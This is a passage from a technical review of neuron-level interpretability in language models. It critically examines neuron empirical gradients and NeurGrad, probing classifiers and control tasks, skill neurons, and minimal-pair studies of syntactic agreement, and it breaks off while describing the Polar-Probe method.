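Their prompts came from MyriadLAMA, a dataset with many differently worded prompts for each fact. For each model, from BERT-base to Llama2-70B, they drew 1,000 prompts that the model answered correctly with a single token. They picked neurons at random, shifted one activation at a time by amounts from −10 to 10 in steps of 0.2, and recorded the probability of the correct answer. Testing one neuron on one prompt takes 100 runs, so testing all 352,256 feed-forward neurons in Llama2-7B would take about 35 million runs per prompt.

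Zhao and colleagues call a neuron linear if the shift and the resulting change in probability have an absolute correlation of at least 0.95 for shifts between −2 and 2. They tested 100 neurons on each of 1,000 prompts, or 200 prompts for Llama2-70B. By this definition, 88% to 96% of neurons were linear in three BERT models and 92% to 97% in three Llama 2 models. Correlations fell as the range widened but were still strong at ±10.

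This threshold is more lenient than it sounds. If the probability rises exponentially with the shift, so that the curve is more than seven times as steep at +2 as at −2, the correlation is still about 0.97 and the neuron counts as linear. An earlier technical report, *Linear Effect of Neuron Activations in Transformer-based Language Models* (Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga, 2024), used a threshold of 0.99, which an exponential curve can meet only if its slope varies by a factor of about three or less. At least 89% of neurons in each model met that threshold too, so the curves for most neurons really are approximately straight.

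The slope of the line is the neuron empirical gradient, or NEG. Zhao and colleagues fit a straight line through the origin by least squares. If a shift $\delta_j$ changes the probability by $\Delta p_j$, this gives

$$\mathrm{NEG} = \frac{\sum_j \delta_j\,\Delta p_j}{\sum_j \delta_j^2}.$$

Like the gradient, the NEG has one value for each neuron, prompt and target token. Because the range of shifts is symmetric, the NEG is unaffected by quadratic curvature, the main source of error in attribution patching. Suppose the curve is $\Delta p = g\delta + c\delta^2 + e\delta^3$, where $g$ is the ordinary gradient. The $c$ terms for $+\delta$ and $-\delta$ cancel, and for shifts up to 2 in steps of 0.2 the formula gives $\mathrm{NEG} \approx g + 2.6e$, so only the cubic term makes the NEG differ from the gradient.

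Positive neurons, whose NEG is above zero, were about as common as negative ones: 50.2% against 49.8% in BERT-base, and 46.0% against 45.9% in Llama2-7B. Zhao and colleagues take this to mean that models have no preference for either kind. One would also expect an even split if most neurons were unrelated to the fact in question, since a change in an arbitrary direction is as likely to lower the probability of "Tokyo" as to raise it.

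The remaining 8% of neurons in Llama2-7B had no measurable direction, probably because their effects are so small. In the technical report, Zhao and colleagues added up the absolute gradients of all neurons and got 129.7 for BERT-base but only 0.36 for Llama2-7B. That is an average of 0.0035 per neuron in BERT-base and roughly one millionth in Llama2-7B, so shifting a typical Llama neuron by 10 changes the probability of the answer by about 0.00001. Part of the reason may be that the prompts were selected from questions the model answers correctly. When the probability of an answer is close to 1, the softmax factor shrinks every gradient.

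Effects this small can be lost to rounding in computer arithmetic. Zhao and colleagues stored gradients as 16-bit numbers, with a precision of about 0.00000006, and warned in the first version of the paper that random noise might therefore swamp the gradients of randomly chosen Llama neurons. But that figure is the smallest positive number the format can hold. Between 0.5 and 1, neighbouring 16-bit numbers are about 0.0005 apart, so if the probabilities were also in 16 bits, most single-neuron effects in Llama would be too small to detect. The measurements are meaningful only if the probabilities had higher precision, so the Llama results deserve more caution than the BERT ones.

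### Estimating the slope without interventions

Measuring NEGs directly is too slow for whole models, so Zhao and colleagues looked for a shortcut. They found that the size of the ordinary gradient matched the size of the NEG closely, with an average correlation of 0.96. The signs often disagreed, however. Their solution, which they call NeurGrad, multiplies the gradient by the sign of the activation:

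$$\mathrm{NeurGrad}_i = g_i \times \mathrm{sign}(a_i).$$

They compared three estimates with NEGs measured over shifts of ±2, again for 100 neurons on each of 1,000 prompts. The correlations were:

| Model | Gradient | Integrated gradients | NeurGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | −0.89 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| BERT-large | −0.93 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| BERT-large, whole-word masking | −0.89 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
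| Llama2-7B | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| Llama2-13B | −0.20 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Llama2-70B | 0.03 | not run | 1.00 |

NeurGrad also takes little compute. On Llama2-7B it took 0.16 seconds, compared with 0.15 for the plain gradient and 19.3 for integrated gradients, which need many passes through the model. Integrated gradients ran out of memory on the 70B model.

A correlation pooled over many neurons can make an estimate look more accurate than it is, because the few largest slopes dominate the correlation. If one neuron has a slope of 1 and 99 others have slopes of 0.01 or -0.01, an estimate that gets the large slope right and guesses the signs of the others still reaches a correlation of 0.99. The average error is a better guide to the typical neuron. In BERT-base, NeurGrad's average error was 26 millionths, less than 1% of the average gradient. In Llama2-7B it was 1.3 millionths, about as large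 as the average gradient, and integrated gradients had a slightly smaller error of 1.2 millionths.

The Llama correlations also changed considerably between versions of the work, while the BERT correlations stayed the same. From the first version to the final one, NeurGrad's correlation fell from 0.98 to 0.81 on Llama2-7B and rose from 0.78 to 1.00 on Llama2-70B.

### Why the sign of the activation?

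The correction seems inconsistent with calculus. For small added shifts, the measured slope should match the computed gradient in sign and size, whatever the sign of the activation. Zhao and colleagues explain the linearity with a Taylor expansion that uses the gradient without the correction. Yet in BERT the correlation between the measured slope and the computed gradient is about −0.9.

Neither a mistaken choice of gradient nor numerical noise explains Llama 2's correlations, which lie between −0.20 and 0.30. Accidentally differentiating a loss instead of a probability would have given every model a correlation near −1. Noise could push correlations towards zero, but multiplying the gradient by the sign of the activation brings them back to 1.00, which wouldn't happen if the gradient were noisy.

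One reading fits nearly everything. Suppose the intervention moved activations away from zero, so that a "shift of +1" took an activation of 2 to 3 but an activation of −0.1 to −1.1. The change in the activation is then $\delta \times \mathrm{sign}(a)$, and the slope with respect to $\delta$ is

$$\frac{dp}{d\delta} = g \times \mathrm{sign}(a),$$

which is exactly the NeurGrad formula. If the gradient at −0.1 is +0.02, adding 1 raises the probability by 0.02, but moving 1 away from zero lowers it by 0.02.

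This reading can be checked against other published numbers. If every NEG equals $g_i \times \mathrm{sign}(a_i)$, and gradients average out to about zero, the correlation between gradients and NEGs is

$$r \approx \frac{\sum_i \mathrm{sign}(a_i)\,g_i^2}{\sum_i g_i^2},$$

which is the share of the total squared gradient that belongs to neurons with positive activations, minus the share that belongs to neurons with negative ones. A correlation of −0.89 means that negative activations hold about 94% of the total. That is plausible for BERT, whose neurons use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that never goes below about −0.17. In the technical report, Zhao and colleagues give a minimum activation of −0.17, a maximum of 4.83 and a mean of −0.04 for BERT-base, which suggests that most neurons sit slightly below zero. For Llama2-7B the values run from −21.6 to 7.13 with a mean of zero, so the two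 signs could well be close to balanced, and a correlation nearer zero is what the formula predicts.

The sizes of the errors agree as well. If the sign is wrong for nearly every neuron, the plain gradient should miss the NEG by about twice the gradient's own size. Twice the average gradient is 0.0070 in BERT-base and 0.0044 in each of the two large BERT models. The errors in the final paper are 0.0061, 0.0046 and 0.0045. (The gradient totals come from the earlier report, possibly on other prompts, so an exact match would be a surprise.)

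The middling performance of integrated gradients also makes sense. Zhao and colleagues used the method of Dai and others for comparison, which sets the baseline to zero, so each score is the activation times an average gradient. If the gradient keeps its sign between zero and the activation, this product has the same sign as NeurGrad. It correlates positively with the NEG, but imperfectly, because it is also multiplied by the size of the activation. If the shifts had been ordinary additive ones, integrated gradients should have correlated negatively with the NEG in BERT, where most activations seem to be negative.

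In the first version, Zhao and colleagues multiplied the gradient by minus the sign of the activation, as the technical report also did. The same team's Japanese paper, *ニューロン経験勾配によるモデル出力の制御と言語知識表現の統合* (趙, 江 and 吉永, 2025), still had the minus sign in March 2025. The final version drops it but reports the same correlations for BERT. Two estimates with opposite signs can't both have a correlation of nearly +1 with the same slopes, so at least one of the formulas doesn't match the calculation behind the table. The final formula fits better, because with mostly negative activations the earlier one would have made the plain gradient correlate positively with the NEG.

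None of this shows that the experiments contain an error. The paper describes the intervention as altering activations by amounts between −10 and 10. Checking whether the code adds that amount directly or in the direction of the activation's sign would settle whether the shift is outward. Some other feature of the setup might produce the same pattern. The published numbers alone do not confirm an outward shift, but it explains them better than any of the obvious alternatives.

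If it is right, the NEG measures something slightly different from what its description suggests, and arguably something more useful. It is the effect of a neuron firing more strongly in the direction in which it already fires. Unlike the plain gradient, NeurGrad also doesn't depend on the arbitrary signs of gated neurons. In fact,

$$\mathrm{NeurGrad}_i = \frac{a_i g_i}{|a_i|},$$

so it is the familiar activation-times-gradient attribution divided by the size of the activation. It has the sign of an attribution and the size of a gradient.

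In the technical report, Zhao and colleagues assign zero to any neuron whose activation is exactly zero, so Neuron B from the first section would get a NeurGrad of 0 despite having the largest gradient in that example. Exact zeros are rare (about 1,000 neurons in one BERT model and none in Llama 2), but two neurons with the same gradient get NeurGrads of opposite sign if one activation is just above zero and the other is just below it. NeurGrad also includes the sign of each neuron's activation, so classifiers that use it don't test gradients alone.

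### Many neurons and large changes

Zhao and colleagues then shifted groups of random neurons together in BERT-base and Llama2-7B, moving each neuron in the direction that NeurGrad predicted would raise the answer's probability. Group sizes doubled repeatedly from 1 neuron to 4,096, which is 11% of the feed-forward neurons in BERT-base but only about 1% in Llama2-7B. For shifts of up to 0.5, the correlation between predicted and actual changes declined as groups grew, but stayed at 0.7 or above. For shifts of up to 2 in groups of 4,096 neurons, it remained above 0.8 in BERT-base and above 0.5 in Llama2-7B.

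The decline is what one would expect from interactions between neurons. To second order, the change in probability is

$$\Delta p \approx \sum_i g_i\delta_i + \tfrac12\sum_{i,j} H_{ij}\,\delta_i\delta_j,$$

where $H_{ij}$ measures how much shifting neuron $j$ alters the gradient of neuron $i$. With 4,096 neurons there are 4,096 terms in the first sum and nearly 17 million in the second. If the interactions don't cancel, the ratio of the second sum to the first grows with both the number of neurons and the size of the shift, and both of these did make the outcome less predictable.

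A correlation of 0.7 is weaker evidence here than it might appear. All the shifts in a sweep push towards the answer, so the probability mostly rises, and any steadily rising curve correlates well with a straight line. If the probability grew with the square of the shift, starting from a slope of zero, the correlation would be 0.97. Correlation also doesn't depend on scale, so an estimate that predicted ten times the true effect at every step would still have a correlation of 1. Zhao and colleagues hope to eventually set a probability to a chosen value, and for that the size of the error matters more than the correlation.

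Silencing a neuron can also change its activation by much more than the linear range. In BERT-base, silencing a neuron with a negative activation moves it by at most 0.17. In Llama2-7B, where activations reach −21.6, silencing the most active neurons moves them ten times further than ±2 and outside even the full range of ±10. An activation-based method would pick these neurons first. The single-neuron results don't guarantee that gradients predict the effect of such a large change, and the curvature that Zhang and Wang measured in later layers is a reason for caution.

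Earlier work on attribution patching focused on such failures. *AtP*, from 2024, handles cancellation by repeating the backward pass with the gradient blocked at one later layer at a time, then averaging the absolute values of the resulting estimates. A neuron whose two main paths nearly cancel gets a high score because blocking one path stops it from cancelling the other. This helps researchers avoid missing important neurons, but the score no longer gives the direction or size of the neuron's net effect. The method's other correction, for saturated attention, applies when the intervention changes an attention head's queries or keys directly, so it doesn't help with feed-forward neurons.

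Self-repair also complicates the comparison. When an intervention silences one component of a language model, later components often change their output and partly restore the original answer. A gradient includes any compensation that grows in proportion to the change. If raising a neuron by one unit adds 0.10 to a score directly and a later layer's response takes away 0.07, the gradient is 0.03. But a backup neuron might stay off until the first one has dropped by a whole unit. The gradient doesn't include that backup's response, so it overstates the damage from silencing the first neuron. The actual damage can also be misleading, because it is the loss that remains after the backup has taken over, which may be much less than the first neuron was contributing before.

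### From a predicted effect to knowledge

There is good evidence that a neuron's gradient predicts the size of the effect when that neuron is changed slightly, and in BERT the evidence is very good. This bears on the dispute over whether gradients are mere by-products of the researcher's calculation. A neuron's gradient corresponds to something that happens when its activation changes, so it is relevant to what the model uses.

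But linearity is weak evidence of knowledge. Any smooth function is nearly linear over a short enough range. Zhao and colleagues explain the linearity this way themselves, and add that each neuron matters less in a larger model and so responds more linearly. An untrained transformer, which knows no facts or grammar, would presumably also show linear responses and an even split of signs.

The same applies to their argument that knowledge is a balance among many neurons. Different activations can yield the same output probability in any system where some inputs raise it and others lower it. They also observe that total influence accumulates gradually over all neurons rather than coming from a few. This is evidence against the idea that a handful of neurons control a fact, but a neuron's slope for "Tokyo" can't show whether the neuron links Japan to its capital or just makes place names more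 likely.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their linearity analysis covers only factual prompts with single-token answers. The single-token limit matters little for grammar, since "is" and "are" are single tokens, but scoring only the correct verb is a problem. After "The keys to the cabinet", a neuron can raise the probabilities of "are" and "is" equally while lowering those of all other words. Its NEG for "are" would be positive and its line might be perfectly straight, but it would have no effect on agreement.

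## Reading linguistic knowledge from activations

Researchers who work with activations study what a neuron responds to, which its effect on an answer doesn't reveal. They choose a grammatical property, such as part of speech, and look for neurons whose activations vary with it. Most of this work uses "neuron" in the looser sense, to mean one dimension of the running state after some layer.

### Ranking dimensions with a probe

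The standard method comes from *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018). Researchers run a model over a corpus in which every word has a label, such as "noun" or "verb". For each word, they record the state after every layer and join the results into one long list, which has 13 × 768 = 9,984 entries for BERT. They then train a linear classifier to predict the label by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_i \log P_\theta(t_i \mid w_i) + \lambda_1\lVert\theta\rVert_1 + \lambda_2\lVert\theta\rVert_2^2,$$

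where $t_i$ is the label of word $w_i$, and $\theta$ contains one weight for each pair of dimension and label. The first penalty pushes most weights to zero, which favours a few specialised dimensions. The second spreads weight over dimensions that vary together.

The researchers then use the size of a weight to measure how important its dimension is. For each label, they select the dimensions with the largest weights until these make up a small share of the label's total weight. They combine the selections for all labels and raise the share until the combined set reaches the size they want.

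In *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, Durrani, Sajjad, Dalvi and Belinkov used this ranking to ask how few dimensions are enough. They retrained the classifier on larger and larger pools until its accuracy came within half a percentage point of the accuracy with all dimensions. They tested BERT, XLNet, the recurrent network ELMo and a transformer version of ELMo. Part-of-speech tagging represented morphology, and semantic tagging sorted words into classes such as locations and events. There were two syntactic tasks: chunking, which divides sentences into phrases, and CCG supertagging, which labels each word with a detailed description of how it combines with its neighbours. The smallest sufficient pools were:

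| Task | BERT | XLNet | Transformer ELMo | ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 400 (4%) | 400 (4%) | 430 (6%) | 368 (12%) |
| Semantic tags | 400 (4%) | 400 (4%) | 716 (10%) | 307 (10%) |
| Chunking | 1,000 (10%) | 1,000 (10%) | 860 (12%) | 983 (32%) |
| CCG supertags | 1,500 (15%) | 1,500 (15%) | 2,365 (33%) | 1,014 (33%) |

Using 400 of BERT's 9,984 dimensions, the classifier tagged 95.9% of words correctly, compared with 96.0% using all of them. Syntax needed more dimensions than morphology in every model, and plural proper nouns needed many more than interjections. In most models, the most important dimensions for parts of speech were in lower layers and those for supertags were in higher ones, but in BERT they were spread across all layers. Labels tended to share dimensions more in BERT than in XLNet.

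A pool of 400 dimensions may be enough to predict parts of speech from BERT because the information is nearly everywhere, rather than because it is stored only in those dimensions. Durrani, Sajjad and Dalvi (2021), in *How transfer learning impacts linguistic knowledge in deep NLP models?*, compared classifiers trained on the top 5% of dimensions with classifiers trained on the bottom 5%. In BERT, the top ones gave 96.0% accuracy on parts of speech and the bottom ones gave 94.9%. The gap was just as small in RoBERTa and somewhat larger in XLNet (96.5% against 91.2%). In the 2020 experiments, masking everything except BERT's bottom 20% had cut accuracy to 17%, but the classifier was not retrained after masking, which presumably explains most of the difference.

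The classifier's weights also depend on the scale of the activations. If two dimensions carry the same information but one has activations ten times larger, the classifier can use the larger one with a tenth of the weight, so using it incurs smaller penalties. Sajjad and colleagues note that the variance of activations differs strikingly between layers and recommend standardising activations before probing. Without this step, a comparison between layers may partly reflect differences in scale.

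### Did the probe learn the task?

*Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains that a probe may memorise parts of speech, mapping the vector for "walk" to the tag "verb" without using the word's role in the sentence. To measure how much a probe can memorise, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so "walk" might count as an adverb in every sentence. A probe can solve this control task only by recognising each word and recalling its tag. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

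On the first layer of ELMo, a linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on real parts of speech and 71.2% on a control task with random ones, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% and 92.8%, so it could memorise almost any set of tags. On finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, the hidden-layer probe did slightly better on the control task than on the real one. With the linear probe, ELMo's first layer had higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4).

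Durrani and her co-authors ran the same check in 2020. For BERT, selectivity on parts of speech rose from 14.5 with all dimensions to 31.7 with the best 400. They took this as evidence that the selected dimensions were linguistic, but a probe on any small pool has fewer weights to memorise with. With 45 tags, the number of weights falls from about 450,000 to 18,000. A random pool of 400 would be a fairer comparison. Subtracting selectivity from accuracy also shows that a probe on the best 400 dimensions still recalls random tags for about 64% of words, so these dimensions carry a good deal of information about word identity.

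*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, one of several replies to Hewitt and Liang, calls it a false dichotomy to ask whether a representation encodes linguistic knowledge or the probe learned it. The paper argues that a probe can only predict labels from information in its input, so researchers should use the most accurate probe available. Its baseline is a table that gives each word the same vector in every context. BERT yielded more information about parts of speech than this table in only five of eleven languages. For grammatical relations between words, BERT did better in all eleven, but by at most 12%. The comparison with the table undermines the part-of-speech results more than the control tasks did, because it suggests that identifying parts of speech requires little knowledge of sentences.

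*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a problem with the control task. Its probe reached 74.5% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on the real labels, although other tests suggested that this probe learned the least on its own. The paper traces the contradiction to the assumption that a representation can't contain random labels. A representation that makes individual words easy to recognise makes random tags easy to learn for any probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the representations. A pattern that takes a complex probe or a lot of data to find produces a longer code, so this measure penalises memorising.

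Control tasks are still the standard baseline for probes (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). The more useful development is to design the control around the most likely shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes states from different points in a chain of reasoning, where a probe might succeed just by detecting the position. One of its controls therefore shuffles labels only among states at the same position. All 50 main probes still did better than their controls. A similar control for agreement would compare sentences that share the same nouns.

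### Good probes with bad rankings

Even a selective probe may be a poor guide to which dimensions matter. Researchers had usually judged a ranking by giving its top dimensions to the same kind of probe that produced it. Antverg and Belinkov separated the two. They took two probes, a linear one and a Gaussian one that models each label's activations as a bell curve, and combined each with rankings from both. They added a third ranking, called Probeless, that involves no classifier at all. For a property with two values, it sorts dimensions by the difference in average activation,

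$$r_i = |\,\bar a_i(\text{singular}) - \bar a_i(\text{plural})\,| .$$

They also tried each ranking in reverse and a random ranking. Their main model was multilingual BERT, and they tested 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer.

In almost half of these combinations, every ranking beat the random order, which beat every reversed ranking, as one would hope. In the rest, the choice of probe could matter more than the choice of dimensions. In one group, the Gaussian probe with a random or even reversed ranking outperformed the linear probe with its own best dimensions. In another, the Gaussian probe did so badly that the reverse happened. The linear probe also did better on small sets of dimensions when they came from the Gaussian ranking rather than its own. The Gaussian probe had lower selectivity, so some of its accuracy seems to come from memorising words.

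The rankings were not worthless, since for most combinations the top dimensions did beat the bottom ones with the same probe. But the best ranking for a probe was not the best one for changing the model's output. Antverg and Belinkov tested this by moving the selected dimensions from the average for one value towards the average for the other. They counted a success if the model then predicted the same word in a different form, such as a plural for a singular. For number in Spanish, in the last layer, the results were:

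| Ranking | Successful changes | Dimensions moved |
|---|---|---|
| Probeless | 40% | 80 |
| Linear | 23% | 150 |
| Gaussian | 16% | 140 |

The Gaussian ranking chose the best small sets for probing but usually did worst in these interventions. However, the interventions were large. They moved the top dimension by eight times the difference between its averages for singular and plural words, far more than it normally varies between them. In most combinations, about 400 of the 768 dimensions in layer 2 could be set to zero without changing the predictions. The model may not use these dimensions, or other dimensions may carry the same information.

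### One threshold for each skill neuron

Wang and colleagues did without a trained classifier and studied feed-forward neurons proper. They tuned the trainable vectors in front of each text, called a soft prompt, so that RoBERTa would perform the task. With $\bar a$ for a neuron's average activation at one of the prompt's positions over the training texts, their rule for a new text $x$ is

$$\hat y(x) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a(x) > \bar a\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

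If the rule is right for a share $A$ of the texts, the neuron's score is $\max(A, 1-A)$. A neuron that is above its average on 10% of positive reviews and 90% of negative ones scores 0.9, because the reversed rule is right for 90% of the reviews. Wang and colleagues took each neuron's best position in the prompt and averaged its scores over five separately tuned prompts.

The following table gives the accuracy of the best single neuron on tasks with two classes. "Written prompt" means an ordinary prompt without tuning, and the last column shows the results of the same search in a randomly initialised model.

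| Task | Whole model, tuned prompt | Top neurons, tuned prompt | Top neurons, written prompt | Top neurons, random model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 91.8 | 91.6 | 83.3 | 52.8 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 91.6 | 92.0 | 75.1 | 58.0 |
| TweetEval (sentiment, three classes) | 70.0 | 56.0 | 48.6 | 48.3 |
| MNLI (inference, three classes) | 76.8 | 74.7 | 40.5 | 32.2 |
| QNLI (does a text answer a question?) | 85.7 | 86.0 | 65.2 | 54.3 |
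| AG News (topic, two classes) | 98.8 | 98.9 | 95.9 | 62.7 |
| DBpedia (topic, two classes) | 99.7 | 99.8 | 99.2 | 60.9 |

A single neuron could match the whole model on every two-class task. This is unlikely to be due to chance, because neurons from the random model did worse. The exception was TweetEval with a written prompt, where neurons from the trained model did no better than neurons from the random model.

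A single threshold can separate only two classes. Suppose a neuron's activation is about −1 for contradictions, 0 for neutral pairs and 1 for entailments. A threshold of 0.5 picks out the entailments but leaves the other two classes together. For MNLI, Wang and colleagues therefore split the task in two, entailment against contradiction and neutral against everything else, and trained a small classifier on the best neuron for each. Forty-five part-of-speech tags would need at least six two-way splits, since five give only 32 combinations. Subject-verb agreement has only two classes, so one threshold is enough. The limit comes from the threshold rule and not from activations in general, since the linear probes that Durrani and her co-authors trained on activations could distinguish dozens of tags well.

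The neurons could match the whole model so closely either because they carry the information that the model uses to compute its answer or because they carry the answer itself. Wang and colleagues found few highly predictive neurons when they used average or maximum activations on the words of the text instead of on the tuned prompt. The prompt is trained only to produce the right label, so the neurons may well reflect an answer that the model has already computed. One could test this on the texts that the model gets wrong, where predictions from a neuron that carries the answer should be wrong too.

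### Minimal pairs without a classifier

More recent work on grammar has also moved away from trained probes, and mostly compares a model's activations on the two sentences of a minimal pair. The pairs usually come from *BLiMP* (2019), which has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, such as "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". A program generated them from templates that linguists wrote. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticises the generated sentences for implausible meanings and little variety in structure.

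*Neuron-Level Linguistic Selectivity in LLMs via Minimal Pairs*, from a NeurIPS 2025 workshop, applies this approach to Qwen3, using minimal pairs from BLiMP and from COMPS, which tests knowledge of concepts. It records each neuron's activation at the last token of every acceptable and unacceptable sentence. From these paired activations, it computes a separability score, based on correlation, for how reliably the neuron tells the two kinds of sentence apart. Averaged within each layer, the scores peaked in early layers for syntax and morphology, and in the middle and later layers for concepts and for phenomena that mix syntax with meaning.

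The early peak for syntax seems to conflict with the 2020 results, in which supertagging relied on the higher layers of most models, but the measures are quite different. Averaging over a whole layer favours layers where many neurons differ slightly between the two sentences, while a classifier with penalties selects the few most useful dimensions from any layer.

The most thorough study so far is *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda et al., 2026). It adapts a neuroscience method that *The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute et al.) used to find parts of a model that respond more to sentences than to lists of non-words. For each BLiMP phenomenon and each of seven open models, the study selected the 1% of dimensions whose absolute activation at the last token differed most reliably between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Because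 this method ignores sign, it would miss a dimension that is +2 for one kind of sentence and −2 for the other. The models are newer and larger than BERT, but at 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters they are still small by 2026 standards.

When Kryvosheieva and colleagues split the pairs for a phenomenon in half and repeated the selection on each half, the two sets shared between 63% and 95% of their dimensions, compared with 1% expected by chance. Different phenomena shared 40% on average within subject-verb agreement and 69% within determiner-noun agreement, as in "this cat" and "these cats". The three types of agreement also overlapped with one another by 15% to 23%, compared with 6% to 8% for phenomena that don't involve agreement. Few of BLiMP's other categories had this much overlap among their phenomena. In *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models*, Zhou,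 Chen and colleagues had similarly found, in over 100 models, that the differences in activation between the sentences of a pair matched narrow grammatical categories closely but broad ones only weakly.

Minimal pairs don't remove the problem of surface words by themselves. Consider two invented neurons, one that fires on the word "annoys" and one that fires when subject and verb don't match:

| Sentence | Grammatical | Fires on "annoys" | Fires on a mismatch |
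|---|---|---|---|
| The cat annoys Tim | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| The cats annoy Tim | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| The cat annoy Tim | No | 0 | 1 |
| The cats annoys Tim | No | 1 | 1 |

Only the mismatch neuron separates the grammatical sentences from the ungrammatical ones across all four. If a set contains only plural subjects, both neurons separate the pairs perfectly, so a balanced set is essential. Even with a balanced set, a neuron that responds to any unexpected word would look like a grammar detector.

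As a control, Kryvosheieva and colleagues took only grammatical sentences, randomly labeled half of them ungrammatical, and repeated the selection. The overlap between halves fell to about 1%. They conclude that template effects can't explain the consistency of the real dimensions. But random labels leave no systematic difference between the two groups, so this control couldn't have detected a neuron like the one that fires on "annoys".

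### When the wording, language or answer format changes

An activation may track particular words or something more abstract, such as whether the subject is singular or plural. Kryvosheieva and colleagues tested this more directly by replacing nouns or verbs in grammatical sentences with others of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning but kept the sentences grammatical. The dimensions that responded most to these swaps overlapped with the agreement dimensions by 13%. The researchers note that this is below the 15% to 23% overlap between different types of agreement, and infer that the agreement dimensions mainly capture syntax. But it is also well above the 6% to 8% overlap between agreement and other grammatical phenomena, so some of the dimensions selected for agreement seem to respond to changes of word in general.

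More encouragingly, dimensions selected on BLiMP overlapped significantly with those selected on other English benchmarks, which differ in sentence length and in how researchers built them. Comparing benchmarks is a better test than splitting BLiMP in half, because both halves come from the same templates.

Changing the language changes nearly every word, so dimensions shared between languages can't be tracking English vocabulary. In Gemma 3 4B, dimensions for agreement in Russian and English overlapped by about 10%, which is ten times chance and about twice the overlap between Russian agreement and other English phenomena. Different types of agreement within Russian shared 22% to 26% of their dimensions. Chinese and English shared only 2%, which is unsurprising because Chinese verbs don't agree with their subjects and the Chinese tests concerned pronouns and the classifier words that go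 with nouns. Across 57 languages, pairs with more similar syntax shared more dimensions for subject-verb agreement (a rank correlation of 0.46).

The amount of overlap also depends on how one selects the dimensions. Antverg and Belinkov found that, in the middle layer of multilingual BERT, the Probeless rankings for number in Spanish and French shared 70 of their top 100 dimensions, where chance would give 13. The Gaussian rankings were rarely consistent between languages. A set of dimensions may therefore differ between two languages because of the method, the wording, or a real difference in how the model handles them. Researchers have also looked for neurons specific to one language and silenced them, which tests their role more directly.

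There is much less evidence on answer formats. Wang and colleagues replaced the label words with random ones and tuned new prompts. The rankings of neurons stayed similar, with an average correlation of 0.87. This counts against the idea that skill neurons merely promote a particular output word, though they might still encode the model's decision in a more general form. Switching from tuned to written prompts had a greater effect. Accuracy on MNLI fell from 74.7% to 40.5%, where guessing gives 33.3%. These scores come from a new search for neurons with each prompt, so they don't show whether the same neurons still ranked highest.

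All seven tasks are classification tasks, and none tests grammar. *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* (2026) also points out that a model can pick the right multiple-choice option by luck, and that a method that counts lucky answers as successes may credit the wrong neurons.

The model's activations on "The keys to the cabinet" are the same whether the researcher compares "are" with "is" or "were" with "was", because the text is the same. If the prompt instead asks whether the subject is singular or plural and lists the options, the text changes, and so do the activations after the point where it changes. A neuron that signals a plural subject with both prompts would be good evidence that the model has detected the subject's number. It would not show whether the model has learned that a plural subject takes "are", because that depends on what later layers do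 with the signal.

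## Reading linguistic knowledge from gradients

Every neuron has a separate gradient for each candidate answer, and Zhao and colleagues tested whether these gradients can identify the right answer. They trained classifiers on gradients from Llama and Qwen models, and in most tasks the classifiers picked the right answer more often than the models did. It is less clear how much of this success comes from linguistic knowledge.

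### Twenty-two tasks with one-token answers

A gradient needs a fixed target token, so every question must have an answer that fits in one token. Zhao and colleagues therefore built MCEval8K, a benchmark of 22 multiple-choice tasks with two to five options each. The answer is usually a letter, but some tasks use "yes" and "no" or a number. Besides the linguistic tasks, the benchmark covers content classification, inference between sentences, factual knowledge, "self-reflection" (detecting hallucinated, toxic or stereotyped text) and multilingual tasks. All but one of the 22 tasks have 8,000 questions: 6,000 for training, 1,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing. Each option is correct equally often, so a model that always gives the same answer scores no better than chance.

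In three of the four linguistic tasks, the prompt contains a sentence, a word or phrase from it, and four labels. The model has to choose the right part of speech, phrase type or kind of named entity. In the fourth task, grammatical error detection, the prompt shows two versions of a sentence, much like a minimal pair, and asks which is linguistically acceptable. The pairs come from cLang-8, a corpus of language learners' sentences with corrections.

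Options a and b in Zhao and colleagues' sample item are identical except that a has "10:00 PM" and b has "10:00PM". This is a spacing error rather than a grammatical one, so the task evidently measures proofreading in a broad sense. None of the four tasks isolates subject-verb agreement.

### The three probes

All three probes use NeurGrad, the gradient multiplied by the sign of the activation, which they compute for each neuron and each candidate answer.

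Polar-Probe uses only the sign. For every training question, it records whether a neuron's NeurGrad for the correct answer is positive or negative. The more common sign becomes the neuron's usual sign, and the neurons that show theirs most consistently rank highest. On a new question, the probe counts how many of the selected neurons have their usual sign for each candidate, and picks the candidate with the highest count. If $G_k(t)$ is neuron $k$'s NeurGrad for candidate $t$ and $s_k$ is its usual sign, the prediction is

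$$\hat t = \arg\max_t \sum_k \mathbb{1}\big[\mathrm{sign}(G_k(t)) = s_k\big],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the signs match and 0 if they don't.

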